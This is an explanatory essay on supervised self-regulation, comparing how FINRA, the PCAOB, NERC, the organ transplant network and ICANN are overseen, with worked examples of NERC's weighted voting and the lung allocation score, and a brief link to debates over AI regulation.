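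FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In August 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to act on signs that dealers were coordinating their prices, and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The dealers had captured their regulator, and its lax enforcement protected their profits. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and separated its regulatory work from the running of the market. Academics had found signs of the coordination in published prices before the SEC acted.

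### Who pays for FINRA and who runs it

FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year and receives no money from taxpayers. Member firms pay a share of their revenue, a charge on trades and fees for registering their staff. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, but its own policy is to exclude them from its ordinary operating budget so that it does not depend on them. The SEC does not approve the budget. New fees take effect when FINRA files them, so the SEC has to object afterwards if it thinks a charge is unfair.

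FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber governors from the industry, which prevents the firms from outvoting everyone else. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small, medium and large firms voting separately, which keeps the largest brokers from taking every seat. The public governors cannot have significant business ties to a broker, but they may have worked for one in the past. However, the board rather than an outside authority selects them, and their majority gives less protection if they have to rely on industry colleagues to explain which rules are practical.

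### Who checks the SEC's supervision?

Since 2010 the law has required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. In December 2021 GAO found that the SEC had reviewed FINRA at least 69 times in three years. But Financial Planning's *Watchdog finds deficiencies in SEC's examinations of FINRA* reported that these reviews lacked "outcome-oriented" data, so the SEC could not show what they achieved.

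GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), the most recent report in the series, found that the SEC had begun 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The inspections covered eight of the ten subjects Congress had listed, including conflicts of interest, and the SEC dealt with the other two in separate reviews. In response to the earlier criticism, the SEC had also begun to grade how serious its findings were and to set itself targets.

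The SEC met its target for the share of findings that FINRA agreed to correct. It could not assess its target for how quickly FINRA corrected serious problems, because none of its 2023 findings were serious enough to count. Officials told GAO that they expected such findings to be rare. Their absence might mean that FINRA is well run or that the inspectors looked in the wrong places, and the SEC cannot tell which from this target. The share of findings that FINRA agrees to correct is also a poor measure of whether investors are any safer.

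Outsiders cannot easily judge the SEC's supervision of FINRA, because the SEC classed its specific findings about FINRA as sensitive and GAO left them out of the public version of its report. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* describes GAO's reports as possibly the only regular independent look at this supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes its inspection findings.

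### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Congress set up a different system for auditors, the accountants who check companies' published accounts. Until 2002 the profession largely policed itself, with accounting firms reviewing one another's work. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors for bad ones.

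The SEC appoints all five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, it has been able to dismiss them at will. The SEC also approves the board's rules, and can rewrite them, under much the same procedure that it uses for FINRA. Unlike a FINRA penalty, however, a board penalty can be increased as well as reduced when the SEC reviews it, so the SEC can correct the board when it is too lenient with auditors.

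The PCAOB is also funded differently, mostly through a compulsory fee that the SEC approves every year along with the board's budget. For 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million and a fee of $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers pay the rest. The audit firms that the board inspects therefore supply little of its income and cannot withhold its budget if they dislike its inspections.

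Audit firms have no votes on the PCAOB and do not fund it, but they have other ways to influence it. The board recruited from the profession, and some of its staff hoped to go back. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff who had joined KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and an employee still at the board gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and some of its partners used the lists to improve the files before inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in its internal training exams.

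The SEC's control also exposes the PCAOB to changes of government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate, where the parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the procedure that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

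In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named four new members to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, including a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY. Only one member of the old board stayed. The board's budget for that year was 9.4 per cent smaller than the previous year's, and the chairman's pay fell by 52 per cent. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee that funds the board "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and that the board had to spend it responsibly.

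The new members soon began to reconsider their predecessors' standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their own audits. The SEC had approved the standard in 2024, and the board had already delayed it. Logothetis told staff to ask the public which of its requirements might be unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). By choosing new members, the SEC could get the standard reopened without using its own power to rewrite rules or publishing the reasons required under section 19(c).

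Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board also became more open in one respect by holding the first public consultation on its plans for new standards and research, which Hagy (2026) described in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*.

By the end of November the PCAOB had survived, with a strategy to 2030 and a proposed 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 per cent below the 2025 level. The budget still needed the SEC's approval. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board plans to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This policy directs scarce investigators to cases with victims, but a careless audit can go unnoticed for years before anyone loses money.

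### Has supervised self-regulation worked?

Critics of FINRA usually cite the Madoff and Stanford frauds. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor had inspected for decades. In December 2008 he admitted that his separate business managing clients' money was a fraud, with account statements showing about $65 billion that did not exist. In February 2009 the SEC accused Allen Stanford, whose American brokerage was a FINRA member, of selling fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Investors had bought about $7 billion of them.

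A committee of FINRA's board investigated both failures later that year. It found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted whether the certificates fell within their authority and did not pursue the warnings far enough. FINRA had no authority over Madoff's money-management business, but the committee thought FINRA's examiners had missed some signs at his brokerage that were worth following up.

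The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted several examinations and investigations without uncovering the fraud. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997, but their colleagues in enforcement were slow to act. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a public agency would have caught what a private one missed. They show that a second inspector adds little protection when neither follows up a warning, or when each can treat the problem as someone else's responsibility.

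FINRA's defenders argue that the SEC could never examine every broker itself. Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, are a rough comparison because the SEC inspects them alone. Around 2011, the SEC examined fewer than one in ten advisers a year, while the SEC and FINRA together examined about half of all brokers. Madoff's fraud was in the advisory business, where FINRA had no role. More inspections are not necessarily better ones, but the difference is large, and brokers pay for most of the extra inspections.

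The PCAOB weakens this defence because it shows that a government can make private firms pay for inspections without letting them elect the inspector's governors. Congress could have let the SEC or a new board charge brokers the same kind of compulsory fee. FINRA's design adds the firms' own participation, which brings in people who know how brokers work but also gives the firms a chance to shape the rules in their favour.

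*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) applies this history to the current debate over AI regulation, in which Lawfare has published a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Steele accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but argues that they could never be all of it. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The price-fixing on Nasdaq supports his warning, because established dealers gained from weak enforcement until the SEC intervened. The Madoff and Stanford cases are a problem for any plan that relies on a public supervisor, because the SEC failed in both as well.

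The SEC's powers over the two bodies differ most in appointments, money and penalties:

| | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | Member firms elect seven governors; the board selects the public governors | The SEC appoints all five members |
| When can the SEC remove board members? | After a hearing, for wilful violations, abuse of authority or unexcused failure to enforce the rules | At will |
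| Who approves new rules? | The SEC, or nobody if it misses its deadline; some rules take effect on filing | The SEC, under much the same procedure |
| Can the SEC rewrite rules? | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves the budget? | FINRA's own board | The SEC, every year |
| Who pays? | Mostly the firms it regulates | Mostly public companies, with a smaller share from brokers |
| How can the SEC change a penalty on review? | Reduce or cancel it | Reduce, cancel or increase it |
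| How can the SEC punish the body? | Censure it, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration | Censure it, limit its activities or relieve it of enforcement duties |

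## What happens when the regulator can reject a standard but not write one?

The SEC can rewrite the rules of both FINRA and the PCAOB. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, has no such power over the standards that keep the grid stable. A private non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts them. FERC can approve a draft, send it back, or tell NERC to draft a standard on a particular subject.

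Utilities founded NERC in 1968 after a blackout across the Northeast, and for almost forty years its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the local utility's alarm software failed to warn its operators. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Draft bills to make such standards mandatory had existed since 1998, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), but Congress acted only after the blackout. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act and made the standards enforceable.

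One reason to leave the drafting to a private body was that the grid crosses the Canadian border. New York and Ontario share a connected system, and an American agency cannot write rules for Ontario.

### What section 215 allows FERC to do

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, lets FERC certify a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified NERC in 2006. The standards bind every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid.

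FERC may approve a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. The statute sets no deadline for this decision, and a standard takes effect only when FERC approves it, so the old rule stays in force if FERC does nothing. By contrast, a FINRA rule takes effect if the SEC misses its deadline. If FERC rejects a standard, it must send it back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard that addresses "a specific matter".

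Lawyers disagree about how specific FERC's orders to NERC can be, a problem that *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* examines. NERC would still choose the remedy if FERC told it to deal with frozen sensors at power plants, but FERC would in effect be writing the standard if it told NERC to require a heater of a certain power on every sensor.

The Act also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but does not define the phrase. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress told NERC to "rebuttably presume" that certain regional proposals are sound. It did not tell FERC to presume the same about NERC's drafts, so "due weight" probably means something weaker. FERC must not defer to NERC on competition. It should therefore have good technical reasons before it rejects NERC's choice of a temperature threshold, but it must decide for itself whether the threshold gives gas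 plants an unfair advantage over wind farms.

FERC has firmer control over NERC's budget and penalties than over its standards. It approves the budget every year. A NERC penalty cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC, which can uphold, modify or cancel it. FERC can also penalise a company directly, even if NERC is lenient.

FERC cannot alter a standard, but it can change NERC's rules of procedure on its own initiative, including how NERC votes on standards, after public notice and comment.

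### How three votes can block a standard

NERC divides its voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, electricity generators and large customers. Under NERC (2008), approval requires at least 75 per cent of the voters registered for a ballot to respond and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote to be in favour. Each segment has equal weight, however many members it has, but a segment that casts fewer than ten votes counts for less.

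NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes this invented ballot:

| Segment | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Load-serving utilities | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
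| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| **Total** | **346** | **116** | **5.491** |

Nobody in the two segments for electricity customers voted for or against, so those segments drop out. The weighted vote is the average of the other eight:

5.491 ÷ 8 = 0.686

The standard passes. Now suppose three of the seven generators who supported it change their minds. The generators' share in favour falls from 7 in 17 to 4 in 17, or 0.235, and the total falls to 5.314:

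5.314 ÷ 8 = 0.664

The standard fails, although 343 of the 462 votes, or 74 per cent, are in favour. It would take 38 transmission owners to have the same effect, because each has a much smaller share of its segment's vote.

A single segment cannot block a standard that all the others support. If seven segments voted unanimously in favour and one unanimously against, the standard would win 87.5 per cent of the weighted vote. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) states that no single interest category can defeat a proposal. But a controversial standard divides most segments, and a small group with a lot to lose can then decide the result. Some drafts do fall short of the required vote. In November 2014 a draft standard on transmission operations won only 60.21 per cent of the weighted vote, according to NERC's *Ballot Results* (2014).

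In 2010, after industry voters rejected a change that FERC had ordered, FERC used its authority over NERC's procedures to demand a remedy. NERC adopted section 321 of its rules, which lets its board of trustees take over a standard that FERC has ordered and, as a last resort, adopt it without the usual majority. The trustees are independent of the industry, but they are still the private body's board, and FERC has to wait for them to use this power.

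### Cold-weather rules for power plants, 2011 to 2025

Power plants can freeze. Ice blocks the thin pipes that carry pressure readings, the controls receive false data, and the plant shuts down just as people turn up their heating. In February 2011 this happened across Texas. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended better winter preparation, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. It took more than fourteen years to reach the latest version of a mandatory standard:

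| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold disrupts 210 generating units in Texas; the grid operator cuts off 4,000 megawatts of demand | – |
| January 2018 | Another cold spell causes plant failures in the south-central states | 6 years 11 months |
| July 2019 | FERC and NERC staff report on the 2018 event | 18 months |
| February 2021 | Winter Storm Uri: at least 210 people die and over 4.5 million lose power; Texas has about 34,000 megawatts of capacity unavailable for two days | 19 months |
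| August 2021 | FERC approves a standard, filed in June, that requires plants to have winter plans | 6 months |
| November 2021 | Official report on Uri makes 28 recommendations | 3 months |
| 28 October 2022 | NERC files the first version of a fuller standard, EOP-012 | 11 months |
| 16 February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes | 3½ months |
| 16 February 2024 | NERC files the second version | 12 months |
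| 27 June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders five more changes within nine months | 4½ months |
| 10 April 2025 | NERC files the third version | 9½ months |
| 18 September 2025 | FERC approves it, effective 1 October | 5 months |

EOP-012 requires each owner to calculate an extreme cold temperature for its plant from local weather records. An existing plant must be able to run at that temperature, or its owner must draw up a plan to fix the problem. New plants must meet a harder test, which includes running for 12 hours in a 20-mile-an-hour wind.

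The disputes were mostly about exceptions. The second version let an owner avoid adding freeze protection by declaring a "constraint", for reasons that included "unreasonable cost" and "good business practices". In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC told NERC to replace these phrases with terms an auditor could check, and to review every declaration. It also wanted shorter repair deadlines and prior approval for extensions.

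FERC found the first two versions inadequate, but it approved them and ordered amendments. Remanding them would have left an even weaker rule in force while NERC tried again. Suppose 30 plants would freeze under the existing rule and the regulator wants to reduce that number to 5. If the private body proposes a standard under which 20 would freeze, the regulator does better to approve it. A regulator therefore has reason to accept weaker proposals when the existing rule is worse. FERC's power to order a better version helps, but each order starts another round of drafting.

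The third version removed the disputed phrases and listed the circumstances that could justify an exception. Each exception requires approval, usually from a regional body that enforces the standards on NERC's behalf. If a plant freezes, its owner has to fix it before the following December and has up to three years to fix similar plants. Owners can still claim an exception if freeze protection would cost so much that they would close a plant early or abandon a new one.

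The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators argued that these financial exceptions were too subjective. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) left them in. After more than four years of revisions, the commissioners thought certainty mattered more than any further improvement. They ordered NERC to report on the exceptions every two years until 2034. The only change they made themselves was to move the standard's starting date from January 2026 to October 2025, so that it would cover the whole winter.

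### Did consensus drafting delay protection?

The case against NERC's process is that people spent winters at risk while the industry negotiated. In December 2022, two months after NERC filed the first version of the standard, Winter Storm Elliott at its worst point left about 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity in the eastern grid unexpectedly unavailable. FERC pointed out in its orders that the industry had known since at least 2011 that plants needed to prepare for cold weather.

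In Texas, by comparison, the legislature responded to Winter Storm Uri by telling the state's utility commission to write winter rules. The commission adopted the first of them in October 2021, eight months after the storm. That rule mostly required plants to fix known problems and follow recommendations from 2012. Detailed temperature standards followed in 2022. The commission, which could write its own rules, moved faster than NERC, partly because it started with a simpler rule.

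NERC's defenders say the time spent on the standard produced rules that plant owners could follow. The standard applies to 1,314 owners, whose equipment ranges from gas turbines to wind farms. Some wind turbine towers cannot operate safely below a certain temperature, even with heaters. A badly drafted rule could also force the closure of old plants that the grid needs in winter. NERC (2025) credited the third version to "significant industry collaboration".

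In NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a task force reported that the board had used section 321 twice in 2024, after more than a decade without using it. The board used it first for rules on solar, wind and battery equipment, and then for rules on cold weather, because the usual process had failed to produce consensus standards on either.

The dates do not support blaming the drafters alone. Between the Uri report in November 2021 and the final approval in September 2025, NERC spent about 33 months drafting the three versions, and FERC spent about 13 months reviewing them. FERC had also allowed some of that drafting time.

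FERC could have ordered NERC to produce a cold-weather standard after the 2011 outages but did not, so its lack of power to write standards does not explain why there was none in the decade before Uri. The missing power mattered more in June 2024, when FERC knew which phrases it wanted to remove but had to wait fifteen months for a version without them to take effect. The SEC could itself have proposed to strike similar words from a FINRA rule. Even with that power, FERC would have found the temperature formula much harder to write without NERC's engineers.

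It is harder to tell how much safer the standard has made the grid. Grid operators avoided deliberate blackouts during the cold spells of January 2024 and January 2025, but state rules and better preparation also helped, and storms differ in which plants they strain and how.

### Changes to NERC's process

The task force found that NERC's 2023 changes to speed up drafting had saved only a modest amount of time. One attempt to send well-studied proposals through a shorter comment process had instead led to more of them going through the longer one.

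The pool of eligible voters also shrank by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and the two segments for electricity customers were chronically short of members. With fewer voters, each vote in a small segment carries more weight, though ballots may be easier to organise.

NERC's board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. Mitchell reports in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that the recommendations include setting priorities for new standards twice a year. This should help NERC start urgent work sooner. Whether it prevents deadlocks like those of 2024 will depend on how the new balloting rules work when a standard is expensive for the people voting on it.

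### Data centres

Large data centres can cut their power demand almost instantly, which can destabilise the grid around them. NERC set up a task force on the problem in August 2024 and had its own timetable for new standards. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file the first of these standards by 31 December. "This schedule NERC has proposed is not optional," said FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

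FERC also told NERC to change its rules so that it could register and directly regulate data centres. The Act covers "users" of the grid as well as owners and operators. But National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) suggests that FERC may never before have tried to apply the standards directly to a class of electricity customers.

The draft standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. The filing came about four months after the order, compared with twelve months for the second version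 of the cold-weather standard.

NERC had a head start, since it had studied the problem for two years. The voting system may also have helped. Generators had to pay for freeze protection and could vote against it in a segment of their own. Data centres would bear much of the cost of the new standards, but the segment for large electricity customers has few members, so the weighted ballot may give them little say over the rules they have to follow.

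FERC has more power over the terms on which data centres connect to the grid. In 2026 it ordered regional grid operators to revise their terms or explain why they were already lawful, according to Mondaq's *Accelerating Grid Access For Large Loads*. If FERC finds those terms unreasonable, it can set new ones itself under another section of the Federal Power Act.

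## Who should review a private body that allocates scarce resources?

Every time a private body allocates a donor organ, it passes over patients it could name, who may die before they can appeal. A pair of donor lungs goes to one patient within hours, and everyone else on the list keeps waiting. More than 109,000 Americans were waiting for an organ in July 2026, and about a dozen died each day, according to WOWO's *Federal Regulators Target Organ Donation Groups, Threaten Decertification for Lowest Performers*. By contrast, a cold-weather standard applies to every power plant of the same kind, and plant owners can argue about it for years before it costs them anything.

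The body also has to rank people, usually with a formula. Experts can estimate how long a transplant patient will survive, but no experiment can show how much an extra year of life should count against a shorter flight for the organ. If a regulator leaves the formula to experts, they also decide how to weigh the two.

Organ allocation is unusually well documented because the American transplant network publishes its formulas and patients have repeatedly challenged them in court. Other private bodies allocate money, such as the Universal Service Administrative Company, which distributes American telecoms subsidies. AI developers may one day have to share out testing capacity.

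### How the lung score ranks patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) is the private network that writes the rules for American transplants. On 9 March 2023, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Transplant Talk* (2023), it began to rank lung patients by a single score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights, which add up to 100, and the weights that the network's board adopted in November 2025:

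| Component | What earns points | 2023 weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Poor chances of living through the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Good chances of living for five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology | A blood type, height or immune system that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 when listed (20 of the original points) or having once donated an organ (5) | 25 | 23.61 |
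| Placement efficiency | Being listed at a hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

Take two invented patients, Ruth and Omar. Without a transplant, doctors expect Ruth to live for half of the next year and Omar for three-quarters of it. If *W* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in that year, the 2023 formula is:

waiting-list points = 25 × (25^(1 − *W*/365) − 1) ÷ 24

For Ruth, 25 to the power of one half is 5, so she gets 25 × (5 − 1) ÷ 24, or 4.17 points. Omar gets 1.29. A patient with only days to live would get nearly all 25. If points rose in a straight line as life expectancy fell, Ruth would get 12.5, so the curve strongly favours patients who are close to death over those who are very ill but have longer to live.

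Ruth and Omar can both expect to live for four of the five years after a transplant, which earns each of them 20 points. Both have blood type O, worth 5 points. Their scores differ only because of distance. Ruth's hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor, and Omar's is 50.

| | Ruth, 2023 weights | Omar, 2023 weights | Ruth, distance weight of 15 | Omar, distance weight of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
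| Waiting-list survival | 4.17 | 1.29 | 3.94 | 1.22 |
| Post-transplant survival | 20.00 | 20.00 | 18.89 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 9.83 | 11.53 | 14.75 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | **36.85** | **36.12** | **39.08** | **39.58** |

Under the 2023 weights, the lungs go to Ruth. If the weight on distance rises from 10 to 15 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the lungs go to Omar, even though neither patient's health has changed. The board also adopted a new distance scale that penalises long journeys more heavily. With that scale, Omar would lead by more than 5 points.

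Transporting lungs a shorter distance costs less and keeps them in better condition, while transporting them farther reaches sicker patients. According to the transplant specialist Valapour, the network set some of the original weights through "revealed preference" analyses, which infer from people's choices how much they value each factor. This is a reasonable way to consult people, but the resulting weights depend on whom the network asks.

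### The network, its contractor and the health department

Congress created the US organ transplant network in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to hire a private non-profit to run it. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) won the first contract in 1986 and kept it for decades. For most of that time, UNOS and the network had the same board.

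In March 1988 HHS required transplant hospitals to join the network and obey its rules to qualify for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people (HHS, 1994). Few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so a private board could in principle have forced hospitals to close. In December 1989 HHS announced that only rules approved by its Secretary would be binding.

The department and the network fought hardest over how widely to share organs. In the 1990s a donated liver usually went to a patient near the donor, even if someone farther away was closer to death. In April 1998 HHS issued *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network* (1998), a regulation known as the Final Rule, which called for wider sharing and priority for the most urgent cases. UNOS and many smaller transplant centres objected, fearing that organs would go to a few large hospitals. Several states passed laws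 to keep organs within their borders.

Congress delayed the rule until October 1999 (HHS, 1999) and asked for an independent study. The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (1999) broadly supported wider sharing of livers and a stronger federal role. HHS then revised the rule to let the network design allocation policies and to set out the Secretary's powers to review them. The revised rule took effect in March 2000.

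Section 121.4 of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *OPTN policies*, 2011) requires the network to send the Secretary any policy that it wants to make enforceable, or that the Secretary asks to see, at least 60 days before the policy takes effect. If the policy conflicts with the Act or the rule, the Secretary can order a revision. If the network does not produce an adequate one, the Secretary can take "such other action as the Secretary determines appropriate" after consulting an advisory committee. The Secretary's authority over these policies goes further than FERC's over grid standards.

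Anyone can also send the Secretary a "critical comment" on a policy already in use. The Secretary may reject the comment, order the network to change the policy, or take other action.

The department rarely used the first of these routes. Judge Newsom (2019), in *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, found that the network had never asked the Secretary to make an allocation policy enforceable. Hospitals complied voluntarily. In almost 20 years, the department had not referred any allocation policy to the advisory committee. The Secretary had extensive formal powers but used them only when prompted by a lawsuit.

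### The lung lawsuit of 2017

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, aged 21, was in intensive care in New York, kept alive by an artificial lung. The network offered lungs first to patients in the donor's "donation service area", one of 58 territories assigned to the organisations that recover organs. Glazier (2018), in *The Lung Lawsuit*, explains that officials had drawn these territories for administrative purposes. The territories ranged from 4,000 to 800,000 square miles. If lungs became available in New Jersey, less than four miles from Holman's bed, every matching patient in the New Jersey area would get an offer before she did.

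Holman's lawyers filed a critical comment on 16 November and sued HHS three days later. On 20 November a judge refused to set the policy aside but ordered an emergency review. The appeals court then shortened the deadline to 24 November. HRSA, the agency within HHS that supervises the network, told it to review the policy but didn't specify an outcome (HRSA, 2017). The network's executive committee met twice that week and voted unanimously to replace the territories with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. The change took effect at 8 p.m. on 24 November, according to UNOS.

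Glazier, who sat on the network's board, contrasts that week with the ten years it took to change kidney allocation significantly. She defends the haste, arguing that a court would otherwise have written the policy. Shepard, UNOS's chief executive, likewise wrote in *UNOS Lung Allocation Policy* that UNOS acted "to protect the community's ability to shape OPTN policy". Both explanations fit DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulation.

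The new policy was temporary, and HRSA gave the network a year to consult the public and then confirm or replace the policy. The public comment period ran from January to March 2018, and the board reconsidered the policy that June, according to OPTN's *Modifications to the Distribution of Deceased Donor Lungs* (2018).

Later evidence suggests that Holman's lawyers were right about the territories. Pulmonary Hypertension News' *Patient's Lawsuit Put Emphasis on 'Urgency' in Deciding Organ Transplants in US* cites a 2018 study which found that, under the old policy, location affected a patient's chance of a transplant much more than lung health did. OR Manager describes a study of 24,368 patients, in which fewer died or left the waiting list after the 2023 score replaced the circles. RT Magazine reports that the most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die waiting than before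 the 2017 change. The study compares different periods, during which surgeons also learned to use lungs they would once have rejected, so the new rules may not explain all of the improvement.

### The liver litigation

The network had been arguing about livers for longer. Under its 2013 policy, to take Newsom's example, a liver from Charleston would go to a moderately ill patient in Memphis, 600 miles away, before a critically ill patient in Atlanta, 266 miles away. In December 2017 the board approved a compromise that gave the territories less influence. Patients filed a critical comment the following May and sued in July. On 31 July 2018 HHS ordered the network to adopt a policy without territories by December.

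Judge Totenberg (2020), in *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, describes how the deadline rushed the process. The network allowed just over three weeks for public comment. Late on the last evening, staff circulated a barely readable spreadsheet of 1,200 comments, and the liver committee met at 8:30 the next morning. Seventeen comments from major institutions never reached its members. The committee voted 11 to 9 for a plan that favoured patients closer to the donor. A month later, on the day of the deadline, the board chose the rival plan, which gave more priority to the sickest patients within 500 nautical miles.

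Fourteen transplant centres, mostly in the South and Midwest, and four patients sued to stop the policy. They argued that the Secretary should have referred such an important policy to the advisory committee and published it for comment. The appeals court held in 2019 that the regulation required these steps only for policies that the network wanted to make enforceable or that the Secretary had formally asked to review. The policy therefore did not receive the department's most thorough form of review, even though it affected every liver patient in the country and the department had ordered the network to write it.

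Advisory Board's *Liver transplant allocation rules are changing. Here's what you need to know* (2020) reported that Totenberg refused to block the policy in January 2020, which allowed it to take effect. She found that it met the minimum legal standard but criticised the disruption that HHS and UNOS had caused. A court could decide whether the process was lawful, but not whether Atlanta or Memphis should get the liver.

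### Congress ends the single contract

The Senate Finance Committee began investigating UNOS in 2020. At a hearing in August 2022, it reported that 249 transplant recipients had developed diseases from donated organs between 2008 and 2015, and that 70 of them had died. Such cases were rare, since surgeons transplanted well over 150,000 organs from deceased donors in those years. But the committee also accused UNOS of weakly supervising the local organisations that recover organs, and of relying on outdated technology.

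HHS had few alternatives to UNOS. The 1984 Act required a single non-profit contractor with experience in transplants, and a later cap limited federal payments for the work to $7 million a year. In September 2023 Congress removed the cap and let HHS divide the work among several contractors. HRSA hired the American Institutes for Research, a research organisation with no history of running transplants, to support a board separate from UNOS's. The Institutes' *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System* describes this work as modernising the network's governing body. UNOS at first kept other work, including the matching software.

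The department also became much more willing to give orders. In February 2025 HRSA (2025) used its power to act on critical comments to direct the network to address "out of sequence" allocation, in which a recovery organisation skips patients on the list. The New York Times reported that month that this had happened in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors the year before. Skipping patients can save a kidney that would deteriorate while one hospital after another refused it, but it can also favour a hospital that the recovery organisation finds easy to deal with.

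### ICANN, an allocating body without an overseeing government

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's naming system, including deciding who may run endings such as .org and .africa. Each ending has only one operator, so when two companies want the same one, at least one of them cannot have it.

ICANN worked under agreements with the US Commerce Department from 1998 until the last contract expired on 1 October 2016. Other governments had long objected to one country's special role. In the department's place, ICANN's by-laws now give an "Empowered Community" of five groups the power to reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its by-laws and remove directors. The groups represent generic domains, country domains, the registries that hand out numerical addresses, ordinary users and governments. To recall the whole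 board, four groups must agree and no more than one may object.

A company or person harmed by an ICANN decision can use the Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own articles or by-laws. The 2016 by-laws made their rulings binding. The arbitrators do not choose the best applicant, and a review can take years, which is longer than a patient waiting for a lung could survive. In July 2016 a company backed by Verisign, the operator of .com, bid $135 million for .web. A rival, Afilias, started a review in 2018. In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had broken its by-laws by failing to rule on Afilias's complaint, and returned the matter to ICANN's board. The dispute led to another review in 2023.

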